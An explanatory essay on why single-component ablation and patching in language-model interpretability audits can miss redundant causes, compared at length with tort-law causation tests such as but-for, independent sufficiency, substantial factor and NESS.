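# Assigning causal responsibility inside AI models when several components each suffice for an output

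## Why removing one component can show nothing

Causal attribution inside an AI model tries to identify which of the model's internal parts caused a particular output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and can be used in audits. Suppose a language model gives a user instructions for something dangerous, and the developer or a regulator wants to know what in the model produced that answer. An auditor with access to the model can rerun it on the same prompt with one part switched off. If the harmful answer disappears, the auditor has found a part that the answer depended on.

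An auditor can switch off each suspect component in turn and get the same harmful answer every time, even when nearly all of them contributed to it. Two components may each have been enough for the answer, so that either makes up for the loss of the other. Or a component that did little in the original run may take over when another is switched off. Switching off one component and rerunning the model is a but-for test, the usual starting point for deciding causation in tort law, the law of civil wrongs: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Tort law has long dealt with injuries that had more than one sufficient cause, where the test can miss real causes for the same reason.

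### Components, ablation and patching

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, the last of which produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. A component is any part of the model that an investigator treats as a possible cause. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the candidates, which include the whole output of a layer, a single neuron (one number in that output), an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) and a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). Neurons and heads are built into the network, so an investigator can go through them one by one. Finding directions takes extra tools, but investigators look for them because the concepts they care about often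 do not correspond to single neurons.

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with an uninformative value and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after damage to it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, its normal value plus random noise, or the value it takes on some other input. To measure the result, the investigator picks a reading of the output, m, such as the logit of the harmful answer, and computes the indirect effect:

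IE = m(component at its normal value) − m(component at the replacement value)

An ablation that changes nothing has an indirect effect of zero. Researchers call that a null result.

Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted, because it replaces a component's activation with its value from a carefully chosen second run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved value, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this test for every other component. Both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark stands, so the swap disturbs only what differs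 between them, whereas zeroing a component disrupts everything it was doing.

Patching can go in two directions between a normal run, which shows the behavior under study, and a corrupted run on a similar prompt, which does not. (The literature calls the normal run "clean".) Noising puts corrupted activations into the normal run to see whether the behavior breaks. Denoising puts normal activations into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a component was necessary to keep the behavior going, while denoising tests whether it was sufficient to restore it.

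### Additive causes, overdetermination and preemption

How much we can learn from removing one component depends on how the components' effects combine. If the effects simply add, removing any one of them lowers the score by the amount it contributed, so ablating components one at a time works well.

An output is overdetermined when more than one set of causes in the same run is sufficient to produce it. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If only one child had thrown, the bottle would still have broken. Under the but-for test, a throw is a cause only if the bottle would not have broken without it, so neither throw counts as a cause.

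In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another, which would have produced it, can act. In a version from David Lewis's *Causation As Influence*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it before Billy's arrives. Almost everyone agrees that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. But without her throw, his rock would have broken it, so the but-for test again fails to identify her throw as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) says that a single-cause but-for test fails in both patterns because intervening on any one candidate leaves the outcome unchanged. In language models, Billy's role is played by backup heads, which are attention heads that do little until another head is removed.

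Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* attributes the difficulty to two different relations that are both called causation. One is dependence, where the effect would not have occurred without the cause, and the other is production, where the cause brings the effect about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering even though the shattering did not depend on it. An auditor who asks what brought about a harmful answer is asking about production, but ablation measures dependence. The mismatch is easy to overlook because the two relations occur together in most everyday cases.

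An audit also needs to distinguish between two kinds of redundancy. If two rocks hit a bottle together, they are equally responsible for breaking it, but a rock that arrives after the bottle has broken is not responsible at all. When ablating a single component leaves the output unchanged, that component could be like either of the simultaneous rocks or like the late one, or it could have played no part in either pattern.

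### A four-component example

Suppose an auditor has narrowed the suspects to four components, A, B, C and D. Each is on or off, and the lower-case letters a, b, c and d equal 1 for on and 0 for off. A harm score adds up their contributions:

harm score = 2a + b + c + 0.5d

The model gives the harmful output whenever the score is 2 or more. In the run under investigation, all four components are on, so the score is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. In one experiment, the auditor starts from this run and switches off one component at a time. In another, the auditor starts with all four off and switches on one at a time.

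| Component | Score with only this one off | Harmful output? | Score with only this one on | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | yes | 2.0 | yes |
| B | 3.5 | yes | 1.0 | no |
| C | 3.5 | yes | 1.0 | no |
| D | 4.0 | yes | 0.5 | no |

The actual score is 2.5 above the threshold and the largest single contribution is 2, so switching off any one component leaves the score above the threshold. The harmful output would still occur, so no single component counts as a cause of it under the but-for test.

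Switching components on one at a time works better, because it finds A. But an auditor who stopped there would wrongly name A as the only cause, since B and C together also reach 2 with A switched off. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this kind of miss with two logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so noising any one of them breaks it, while denoising one alone does nothing. An OR gate needs only one input, so the results are reversed. The four-component example has an AND gate inside an OR gate: the harmful output appears if A is on, or if B and C are both on. Noising B or C doesn't change the output because A still satisfies the OR gate, and denoising only one of them has no effect because the AND gate needs both.

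In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add an ADDER gate for additive causes. They prove that noising fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates, and that denoising fully recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. They recommend running both and combining the results. This is sensible, but their analysis assumes that gates feed directly into the output, and the gate joining B and C in the example does not. Running both experiments on one component at a time still identifies only A.

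Removing two components at once can show effects that single ablations miss. With A off, the score is 2.5. Switching off B as well lowers it to 1.5, which stops the harmful output, and switching off C instead of B has the same effect. So B and C do affect this output, but only under conditions that no single ablation creates. D never affects whether the harmful output appears, because the other three components can only add up to 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and adding D's 0.5 never moves any of those totals across the threshold. Yet ablating D alone left the output unchanged, just as ablating B alone did.

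### The general argument, and the objection that networks are continuous

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this problem runs throughout interpretability research. The field's causal methods rest on Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation, on which E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Lewis later responded to doubts about preemption by proposing a revision that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls fairly radical. Mueller writes that interpretability researchers have often assumed the theory's benefits and ignored its pitfalls.

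Mueller grants that two rocks hitting a bottle at once is a contrived case, since simultaneous sufficient causes are rare in everyday life. They should be much less rare in a neural network. The n neurons in a layer all act at once on the components that receive the layer's output, and some of those neurons probably do similar work. Engineers can also prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. Mueller concludes that ablation methods probably miss more components than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many or of what kind. The evidence from pruning is only suggestive, because it shows that a network has more parts than it needs, not that two particular parts each sufficed for a particular output.

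Mueller thinks missing even a few causes would be a problem, because the misses may not be random. Some kinds of behavior may be stored more redundantly than others, and a method that overlooks redundant causes will tend to miss those kinds in particular. If a harmful behavior is one of them, repeating the same one-at-a-time test more carefully will not help find its causes.

Most interpretability researchers would object that networks are continuous. Unlike a bottle, which is either broken or whole, a logit can fall a little, so removing a contributing component should have a visible effect even when the final answer survives. This objection looks strong in the four-component example. The scores after each removal (2.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.0) are all below 4.5, so an auditor who had recorded them would have noticed all four components. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory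 work partly because a yes-or-no measure can make significant contributors look unimportant when none of them crosses the threshold alone.

Mueller agrees that graded measures make partial causes easier to handle, but replies that they do not remove the problem. If two neurons can each push a downstream component close to its maximum, both together push it hardly any further, so removing either one barely changes it. In the four-component example, if a later layer capped the harm score at 2, the measured score would be 2 before and after each of the four removals, and the graded measure would be no more useful than the yes-or-no one.

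The other reply is that researchers usually turn these graded results back into binary ones. They choose a cut-off, keep the components whose effect exceeds it, and present those as the circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behavior. In the example, the four removals lower the uncapped score by 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, so a cut-off of 1.5 would leave only A in the circuit.

Graded measures can also mislead in the opposite direction. Removing D lowers the score by 0.5, so an auditor relying on the score would list D as a contributor to a harmful output, even though D could not have changed whether that output occurred.

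### Keeping the method and testing sets

Mueller considers replacing counterfactuals with other theories of causation. Regularity theories, on which a cause is what regularly goes with its effect, equate causation with correlation. Other theories say that a cause transfers some conserved quantity to its effect, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Many of these alternatives exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings like clinical trials, where nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. In a neural network, however, an investigator can set any activation to any value and run the model again. Mueller would therefore keep counterfactual interventions, apply them to sets of components as well as single ones, and look for ways to make that practical.

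Testing every subset of components soon takes too much computation, since n components have 2^n subsets. Twelve components have 4,096, few enough that Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of selected groups of twelve neurons. For 300 components, the number of subsets has 91 digits. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, and also recommends intervening in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. The component is kept as a cause if either intervention changes the behavior in the right way.

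*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats overdetermination as a main weakness of causal methods, gives a small example of why injection helps. Two internal nodes each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is yes if either node is. An investigator who only checks which parts can reproduce the model's outputs will find that either node alone can, as can both together. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between the two single-node explanations, which are mirror images. If the investigator forces the left node to yes while the input is no, the model outputs yes, but the right-only explanation predicts no and is ruled out. The same test on the right node rules out the left-only explanation, leaving only the two-node explanation. According to the paper, the interventions that separate the candidates are known in advance in this example, but finding them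 in a large network is still an open problem.

Mueller acknowledged that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though Chen and colleagues and Yavuz have since reported evidence of redundancy in trained language models. Mueller also wrote that when several components push towards the same result, their effects will often just add up, so each can be found on its own. Mueller is perhaps too optimistic about preemption, expecting simple ablation to reveal the operating component and miss only the standby, the component that would have taken over. That holds if the standby makes up for only part of the loss, but if it makes up for all of it, ablating the operating component doesn't change the output either.

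### Why a null result is weak evidence

A null result is evidence against a component only to the extent that removing a component with a real role would have given a different result. In an additive system it would have, so a null is good evidence that the component has no role. In a redundant system, removing a real cause can have no effect, just like removing a bystander. The four-component example is the extreme case. If we measure only whether the harmful output appears, removing A, B or C gives the same result as removing D, so the four single ablations contain no information about which components matter.

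*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examined a small network evolved to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The researchers silenced each neuron alone, then silenced many different combinations and averaged each neuron's contribution across them. Silencing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect on the score, but it was the most influential neuron when averaged across the combinations. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did no visible harm. The network was tiny and played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. The experiment is therefore good evidence that single removals can mislead this badly, but it provides little evidence about how often they do in large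 models.

Language-model training can produce the same pattern. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit with a readable grammatical function changed the network's next-word predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each feature over many units and no single unit was necessary. It proposes ablating the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

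Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that removing an important component can have no effect even when no other component compensates for it. In the paper's mathematical model, components add their contributions to a reading, and the sign of the reading is the decision. Patching a component shifts the reading by the difference between its contributions on two inputs. Ablating it, which Khemais does by editing the network's weights, removes only its contribution on the current input.

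Deleting a component can leave a decision unchanged even when changing that component's value would reverse it. Suppose the sign of a total determines the decision, and two components each contribute −1 on one input, for a total of −2, and +2 on another, for a total of +4. Patching either component, by copying its value from the second input into the first, gives −1 + 2 = +1 and reverses the decision. Ablating, or deleting, either component leaves −1 on the first input and +2 on the second, so neither decision changes, even though nothing compensates for the deletion. Khemais describes this as a regime in which patching overstates a component's importance and ablation understates it.

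A null result shows only that the output did not need this component, given everything else that was running at the time. An auditor can strengthen the finding by repeating the removal with different combinations of the other components on and off. In the four-component example, removing D makes no difference to the harmful output in any of the eight on-off settings of A, B and C, so the auditor can reasonably drop D from the list. Removing B does change the output when A is off.

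## The tests courts use when causes are redundant

Anyone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury. Courts normally use the but-for test, but they have known for at least a century that it can fail when an injury had more causes than were needed to produce it. Judges and scholars have tried three other tests for these cases: whether a cause would have been sufficient by itself, whether it was a "substantial factor" in the injury, and whether it was a necessary part of some sufficient set of causes.

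### Factual causation and the rest of a negligence claim

Causation is only one part of a negligence claim. The defendant must have owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it by being careless. The breach must also be a factual cause of the harm, meaning that it helped bring the harm about. The harm must also fall within the scope of the defendant's liability, a limit called "legal cause" or "proximate cause" in older cases. Courts decide this by asking whether the harm was among the foreseeable risks of the careless conduct, and policy and practical judgment influence their answer.

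Justice Kafker's opinion in the Massachusetts case *Doull v. Foster* (2021) shows that a defendant can breach a duty without being liable, if the breach did not cause the harm. Laura Doull went to her doctor's practice three times in the spring of 2011 complaining of shortness of breath, and a nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, attributed it to asthma and allergies. Doull had blood clots in her lungs, and in 2015 she died of the resulting disease. A defense expert testified that the disease was already too established for an earlier diagnosis to have made a difference. The jury found that Foster had been negligent in missing the clots but that her negligence had not caused Doull's injuries or death, so she was not liable.

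Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues that courts should keep the factual question of what contributed to a harm strictly separate from the question of how far responsibility should extend. He blames much of the confusion on the Restatements of Torts, non-binding summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. The first two Restatements used phrases such as "legal cause" that merged the two questions. The older phrase "proximate cause" is no clearer. In a study Wright cites, almost a quarter of the people interviewed took it to mean an approximate cause, an estimated cause or something they had made up.

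Auditors of a model can use only the factual part of this scheme, because an attention head has no duties. Whether a developer should be held responsible for what the head did is a separate question.

Courts also ask whether the careless aspect of someone's conduct caused the harm. Suppose a railway runs a steam engine without a spark arrester, a device that catches sparks, and a spark starts a fire. As Fischer (1992) explains in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, a plaintiff who complains about the missing arrester must show that an arrester would have stopped that spark. This is easy if arresters catch 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they catch only 70%. The answer depends on what the court imagines in place of the careless conduct, much as the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value.

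### The but-for test

The but-for test is the general rule for factual causation in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, finalized in 2010. The defendant's conduct must be a necessary condition of the harm, but not the only one. The plaintiffs in *Doull* argued that the test cannot work when an injury has several possible causes, because then no single one is "the" but-for cause. Kafker calls this a mistake, because a harm can have any number of but-for causes and a jury can consider them one at a time.

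Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, defends the test by arguing that it matches what people ordinarily mean. Someone who asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether you would have gone on sleeping if they had not dropped their shoe. He thinks people ask about sufficiency when they make predictions, such as whether there is enough fuel to reach the next gas station. Tort cases are always about explaining something that has already happened.

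More often, the but-for test fails by counting too many things as causes. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance UK Ltd* (2021), Lord Hamblen and Lord Leggatt of the UK Supreme Court give the example of a cargo lost at sea. The loss would not have happened without the storm, but it also would not have happened if nobody had built the ship or bought the cargo. Courts therefore usually treat the test as a minimum requirement that a cause must meet before they consider anything else about it.

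The but-for test is too strict as a minimum requirement when causes are redundant. In the same judgment, the judges describe two hunters who shoot a hiker at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him instantly, so the test counts neither shot as a cause, as with the two rocks that hit the bottle together. The judges call this result plainly inconsistent with common sense.

### Independent sufficiency

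Lawyers usually illustrate this problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have burned it down. The leading case is *Anderson*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1920. The plaintiff claimed that a spark from a railway engine had started a bog fire that smoldered, then flared up and destroyed his property. The railway blamed other fires in the area. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the jury instruction. If a greater fire had swept over the bog fire before it reached the plaintiff's land, the jurors had to decide whether the bog fire was still "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. If it was, the railway was liable.

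According to a casebook summary, H2O's *Jacob Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Maire Railway Company*, it was unclear at trial whether the railway's fire, the other fires or some combination had burned the property. Lawyers nonetheless took from the case a rule for fires that are each sufficient to cause the damage.

Section 27 of the Third Restatement now contains that rule. When there are several acts, a court considers each one as if the others had not happened. If each would then have been a but-for cause of the same harm at the same time, all of them are factual causes. The rule is based on fairness, since a careless person should not escape liability because someone else's fire happened to be burning too.

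Robertson gives a more recent example, *Sanders v. American Body Armor*. A police officer died after two bullets hit him a split second apart, one in the abdomen and one in the chest, and an expert testified that each wound was fatal. The officer's bulletproof vest did not cover his abdomen, but it should have stopped the bullet to his chest. The trial judge ruled for the vest's manufacturer because the abdominal wound would have killed the officer anyway. The appeal court rejected that reasoning but still ruled for the manufacturer on legal causation, a conclusion Robertson finds implausible.

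Fischer argues that failures to act very often produce cases with several sufficient causes. For example, a manufacturer leaves a safety instruction off a label, the user never reads the label, and a bystander is hurt. Neither adding the instruction nor reading the label would have prevented the injury on its own. Kafker describes cases with several sufficient causes as exceedingly rare, which may be true of those involving fires and bullets. But Fischer says that courts frequently fail to notice that cases involving failures to act raise a special problem, so the small number of recognized cases may understate how common redundancy is.

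Independent sufficiency fails when causes suffice only in combination and there are more of them than needed. Suppose three people each put a drop of poison in someone's drink, and two drops are enough to kill. The victim drinks all three and dies. Removing any one drop leaves two, so no drop is a but-for cause. Under section 27's main rule, the court would consider each drop alone, and one drop does not kill. The rule therefore misses all three poisoners, just as switching on one component at a time missed B and C in the four-component example.

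### Substantial factor

For much of the twentieth century, American courts dealt with difficult causation cases by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Weigand traces the phrase to Jeremiah Smith's 1911–12 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Smith did not object to the but-for test. He wanted a better limit on liability than foreseeability, so his proposal concerned what is now called scope of liability.

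The first two Restatements, of 1934 and 1965, used "substantial factor" for two purposes. The test allowed a jury to find that a negligent force was a substantial factor when an innocent force was also active and each was sufficient to cause the harm, as when two fires merge. It also excluded but-for causes that were too trivial to matter. The test therefore made causation easier to prove in some cases and harder in others. In most cases the Restatements still required but-for causation as well, but many courts overlooked this and began to use "substantial factor" whenever an injury had several possible causes.

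The Third Restatement dropped the phrase "substantial factor" because it was confusing and courts had misused it. Kafker gives the same reasons for abandoning it in Massachusetts. A juror who hears the word "substantial" may reject a real cause because it seems too small, or may blame a defendant for serious carelessness without asking whether that carelessness made any difference. He adds that it is odd to call something a substantial factor when it may not have been a cause at all.

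Under *Doull*, Massachusetts juries in most negligence cases use the but-for test, and the judge may tell them that a harm can have more than one factual cause. In the rare case with several sufficient causes, the judge describes two campfires that merge and destroy a hunting lodge, then tells the jurors that they can find causation without but-for causation if the causes were all operating when the harm occurred and each was sufficient alone. *Premises Liability* (2024), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, follows this scheme, with separate options for a single cause, multiple causes and multiple simultaneous sufficient causes.

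The court left the substantial-factor test in place for asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to prove which of many exposures were necessary. Two of the five justices agreed with the outcome but would have kept the test for all cases with multiple causes. Justice Lowy wrote that the majority was trying to clear up confusion that did not exist, and that the change would hurt plaintiffs with legitimate claims. The majority replied that nobody had produced evidence that the old test worked well.

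The majority's new rule has the same gap as section 27, although the wish for a clearer rule is understandable. None of the three drops of poison is sufficient on its own, so the campfire instruction, read literally, does not apply to them. A jury using the old test could at least have called each drop a substantial factor, but the test gave no method for deciding whether it was one.

### The NESS test

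Fischer describes a cause as one necessary element in a complex set of conditions that together bring about a result. A spark sets fire to a dry leaf only if there is oxygen and the weather is right, so the spark, the oxygen and the weather are all causes of the fire. He takes this view from Wright and from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose *Causation in the Law* is the standard philosophical treatment of the subject.

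Wright turned the idea into a test in a 1985 article and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Weigand reports the definition, a condition caused a particular consequence if and only if it was necessary to the sufficiency of some set of actual, earlier conditions. The condition has to be necessary only to that set, not to the outcome as the but-for test requires, so other sufficient sets can exist at the same time.

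With the two fires, one sufficient set contains the first fire, the house in its path and the other conditions needed for burning, but not the second fire. Without the first fire, this set would no longer be sufficient, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. With the poison, any two of the three drops form a sufficient set, and one drop alone is not enough. Each drop is therefore necessary to any pair that includes it, so all three poisoners are causes.

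The Third Restatement includes this idea in a comment on section 27, not in the rule. Comment f says that conduct can be a factual cause even if it was sufficient only together with other conduct, as long as it was necessary to at least one "causal set". In one of the comment's illustrations, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to cause the injury. Any five defendants form a sufficient set in which each member is necessary, so all seven are causes. Weigand complains that the comment has little case law behind it and that it expands section 27 and perhaps contradicts it. He has a professional interest, since he later represented the defendants in *Doull*, but he is right that the comment covers cases that the wording of the rule excludes.

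Kafker takes a much narrower view of causal sets. In a footnote to his opinion, he describes them as an optional way of thinking about multiple causes that leaves the but-for standard unchanged, so a defendant is still a factual cause only if the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's actions. Under this view, causal sets don't help with redundant causes, which is the problem they were meant to solve.

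The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A victim of child sexual abuse sought compensation from one of the great many people who had possessed images of the abuse. Her losses would have been much the same without him, and his conduct alone would not have produced them. The claim rested on a federal restitution statute, but the Court drew on tort law. In passages that Kafker quotes, it said that conduct neither necessary nor sufficient for an outcome "cannot in a strict sense be said to have caused the outcome", but that tort law sometimes needs less demanding causal standards to serve its purposes. It held that the man owed restitution in line with his relative role in the victim's losses.

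*Paroline* and comment f both allow a claim against one of many contributors, but for different reasons. In *Paroline*, the Court relaxed the causal standard because refusing any compensation would have defeated the purpose of the law. Under the NESS test behind comment f, the standard does not need relaxing, because someone who supplies a necessary part of a sufficient set is a cause in the ordinary sense. The NESS explanation is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what produced an output, since fairness to victims does not help identify the components responsible.

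### Many contributors and very small ones

*Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* concerned businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic and claimed on their insurance. Some policies covered losses that followed from cases of disease within 25 miles of the premises. The insurers argued that the local cases had not caused the loss, because the government would have imposed the same national restrictions without them. The judges agreed that it probably would have. But 20 circles of that size roughly cover England, and the insurers' argument would work for nearly all of them. It would imply that the cases in each area had no effect on restrictions that the government imposed because of all the cases together.

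Hamblen and Leggatt explain why they rejected the argument by imagining 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus. They hold that an event that is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself can still be a cause if, in combination with many similar events, it brings about the loss with a sufficient degree of inevitability. The ruling is about what insurers had agreed to cover, so it does not settle the test for tort. But each push also counts as a cause under the NESS test, because if 14 people are needed, each of the 20 belongs to a group of exactly 14 that could not have pushed the bus over without that person.

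The bus example comes from Jane Stapleton, another scholar of causation. In another of her examples, a company's directors vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. Stapleton prefers to extend the but-for question rather than replace it. In her "targeted but-for" test, we set aside the surplus contributors and then ask whether the outcome still depends on the one under examination. For the bus or the board, this is much the same as looking for a sufficient set in which every member is needed.

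Stapleton also wants to replace terms such as "legal cause", "proximate cause" and "substantial factor", which she says obscure the issues. Wright agrees that she has documented the Restatement's failure to separate contribution from responsibility. But he says even the word "cause" is ambiguous, because people sometimes use it for anything that contributed and sometimes only for the contributor that matters most.

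Robertson thinks too many things qualify as causes under the causal-set test. He imagines eight people who each carelessly lean on a parked car at the same time and push it off a mountain. Seven of them each exert 33% of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, exerts 1%. Any three of the others supply 99%, so Harriet and those three form a sufficient set that would be insufficient without her. Under comment f, Harriet is a factual cause of the car's destruction. Robertson says no ordinary thinker could believe she did any harm.

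The result also depends on how the sets are built. In an earlier draft of the Restatement, the seven others each exert 25% and Harriet 2.5%. Three of them plus Harriet reach only 77.5%, while four of them reach 100% without her, so she is not necessary to any sufficient set made up of whole contributions. The drafters still counted her as a cause. As Robertson points out, this requires imagining that a fourth person pushed with only part of their actual force, which is very different from taking the world as it was and removing one act. Component D in the four-component example is in the same position as Harriet in this draft, because its 0.5 would matter only if the auditor could count part of another component's contribution.

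The Third Restatement covers Harriet's case in section 36, which excuses a defendant whose contribution to one of several sufficient sets was trivial. A defendant who carelessly made a trivial contribution is still liable if the harm would not have happened without it. Robertson objects that section 36 presents a factual point as a policy. He argues that courts excused trivial contributors on the ground that they had not caused anything, not that making them pay would be unfair.

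Robertson would return to the Second Restatement's rule, which requires each cause to be sufficient by itself and also substantial. He accepts that this rule leaves out three people who each lean on the car with 50% of the force needed, a case with the same structure as the three drops of poison. He would handle that case through other doctrines, such as concerted action, which treats people who act together as a single cause. In 1904 a New York court used a stretched version of this doctrine against 26 mill owners who had each put a small amount of pollution into a creek. It inferred a common design because each owner knew what the others were doing. This approach can establish liability without determining what each mill contributed, so it would be little help to an auditor who wants to know which parts of a group did something.

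Wright answered this kind of criticism in a 2011 essay that Hamblen and Leggatt quote. His example is a teaspoon of water added to a flood. If a million people had produced the same flood by each adding a teaspoon, he argues, denying that any of them contributed would leave the destruction as an unexplained miracle. He argues that people hesitate to call the teaspoon a cause because they are thinking about blame, and that they would answer differently if asked whether it contributed, "even if only extremely minimally", to the flood that destroyed the property.

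Wright's argument shows that a contribution can be a cause however small it is. The argument is less convincing about Harriet, because the other seven people fully explain why the car went over the edge. Hamblen and Leggatt disagree with Wright for another reason. They do not accept that causation is purely a question of fact, and say that whether one of very many contributors counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off. On Wright's view, the cut-off is a decision about which contributors matter, and the components below it may still have contributed.

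### Preemption

Suppose someone gives a man poison that would kill him at noon, and another person shoots him dead at ten. The law treats the shooter, not the poisoner, as the cause of death, though the poisoner may be guilty of attempted murder.

The but-for test gives this answer if the harm is the man's death at ten o'clock, since without the shot he would have lived another two hours. If the harm is his death that day, the test does not identify the shot as a cause, because he would have died that day anyway. A simple test of independent sufficiency wrongly counts the poisoner as well, since the poison alone would have killed him that day. Section 27 avoids this by requiring that each act alone would have caused the harm at the same time. The Massachusetts instruction is similarly limited to causes that were operating when the harm occurred.

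The NESS test excludes the poisoner because every condition in a sufficient set must actually have held. For the poison to kill the man at noon, he had to be alive until then, and he was not. Any set that describes how the poison kills therefore includes a condition that did not hold. The shot belongs to a set whose conditions all held, since someone fired a loaded gun at a living man and hit him. This reasoning depends on spelling out the process, because a bare list such as "a lethal dose and no antidote" might also seem sufficient. Scholars disagree about what "sufficient" should mean here.

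Timing helps less when the causes are failures to act. In *Saunders System v. Adams*, an Alabama case of 1928, a company had rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without ever pressing the brake pedal. Neither working brakes nor pressing the pedal would have prevented the accident on its own, so the court's reasoning would have cleared both the company and the driver. Robertson treats the two omissions as redundant. Weigand gives the same pattern as an example of preemption, in which only one of the two would be the cause. Neither omission happened at an identifiable moment, so the order of events does not settle which description is right.

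William Prosser, a leading tort scholar, proposed making the company and the driver each pay the victim for destroying the claim against the other. If the brakes had worked, the driver's failure to use them would have been a but-for cause of the accident, and the victim could have sued the driver. The company destroyed that claim by supplying a car without brakes, and the driver likewise destroyed the victim's claim against the company. This approach compensates the victim without deciding who caused the accident, but Robertson notes that few courts have adopted it.

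A cause that never took effect can still change how much the defendant pays. In Robertson's example, a parachutist's parachutes have all failed, and someone shoots him a few seconds before he hits the ground. The shooter may owe nothing, because the victim had only seconds to live. But if the bullet strikes at the moment of impact, the rule from *Anderson* seems to make the shooter pay in full. Robertson acknowledges the tension between these results but would keep *Anderson*, which dozens of courts had followed.

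### When nobody knows who caused the harm

Two other doctrines often appear alongside these tests but deal with a different problem, uncertainty about who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so that each hunter was liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his. This rule is called alternative liability. The American Law Institute adopts it when the plaintiff sues everyone who exposed them to the risk, proves that at least one of them caused the harm, and cannot reasonably prove which.

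The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff said she had developed a tumor because her mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later she could not identify which one had supplied her mother. The court allowed her to recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. The Third Restatement describes this doctrine, market-share liability, as of declining significance.

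Both cases had an ordinary but-for cause, but the evidence to identify it was missing. A perfect recording of the shooting in *Summers* would have shown whose pellet hit the man, and without that shot he would not have lost the use of his eye. A perfect recording of the two hunters who each fatally shoot a hiker would not identify a but-for cause, because the test fails even when all the facts are known.

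Kafker groups asbestos cases with the merging fires because it is very difficult to identify a but-for cause in either. But he also says that in toxic-substance cases but-for causation may be sound in theory, and that the difficulty is proving which exposures were necessary. An auditor who can record every activation in a model and rerun it at will is missing far less evidence than a court is, but redundant components still fail the but-for test even when the record of the run is complete.

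## Turning the legal tests into calculations on a network

Judges and scholars wrote the legal tests for people to apply. To run them on a network, an auditor needs definitions exact enough for a computer to check. Causation researchers have supplied several, all in terms of structural equations.

### Structural equations and the forward pass

A structural equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. Lightning, Match and Fire each equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start the fire, then Fire = max(Lightning, Match). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, then Fire = min(Lightning, Match). The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side sets the left-hand side but not the reverse, so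 a fire that starts some other way doesn't make lightning strike.

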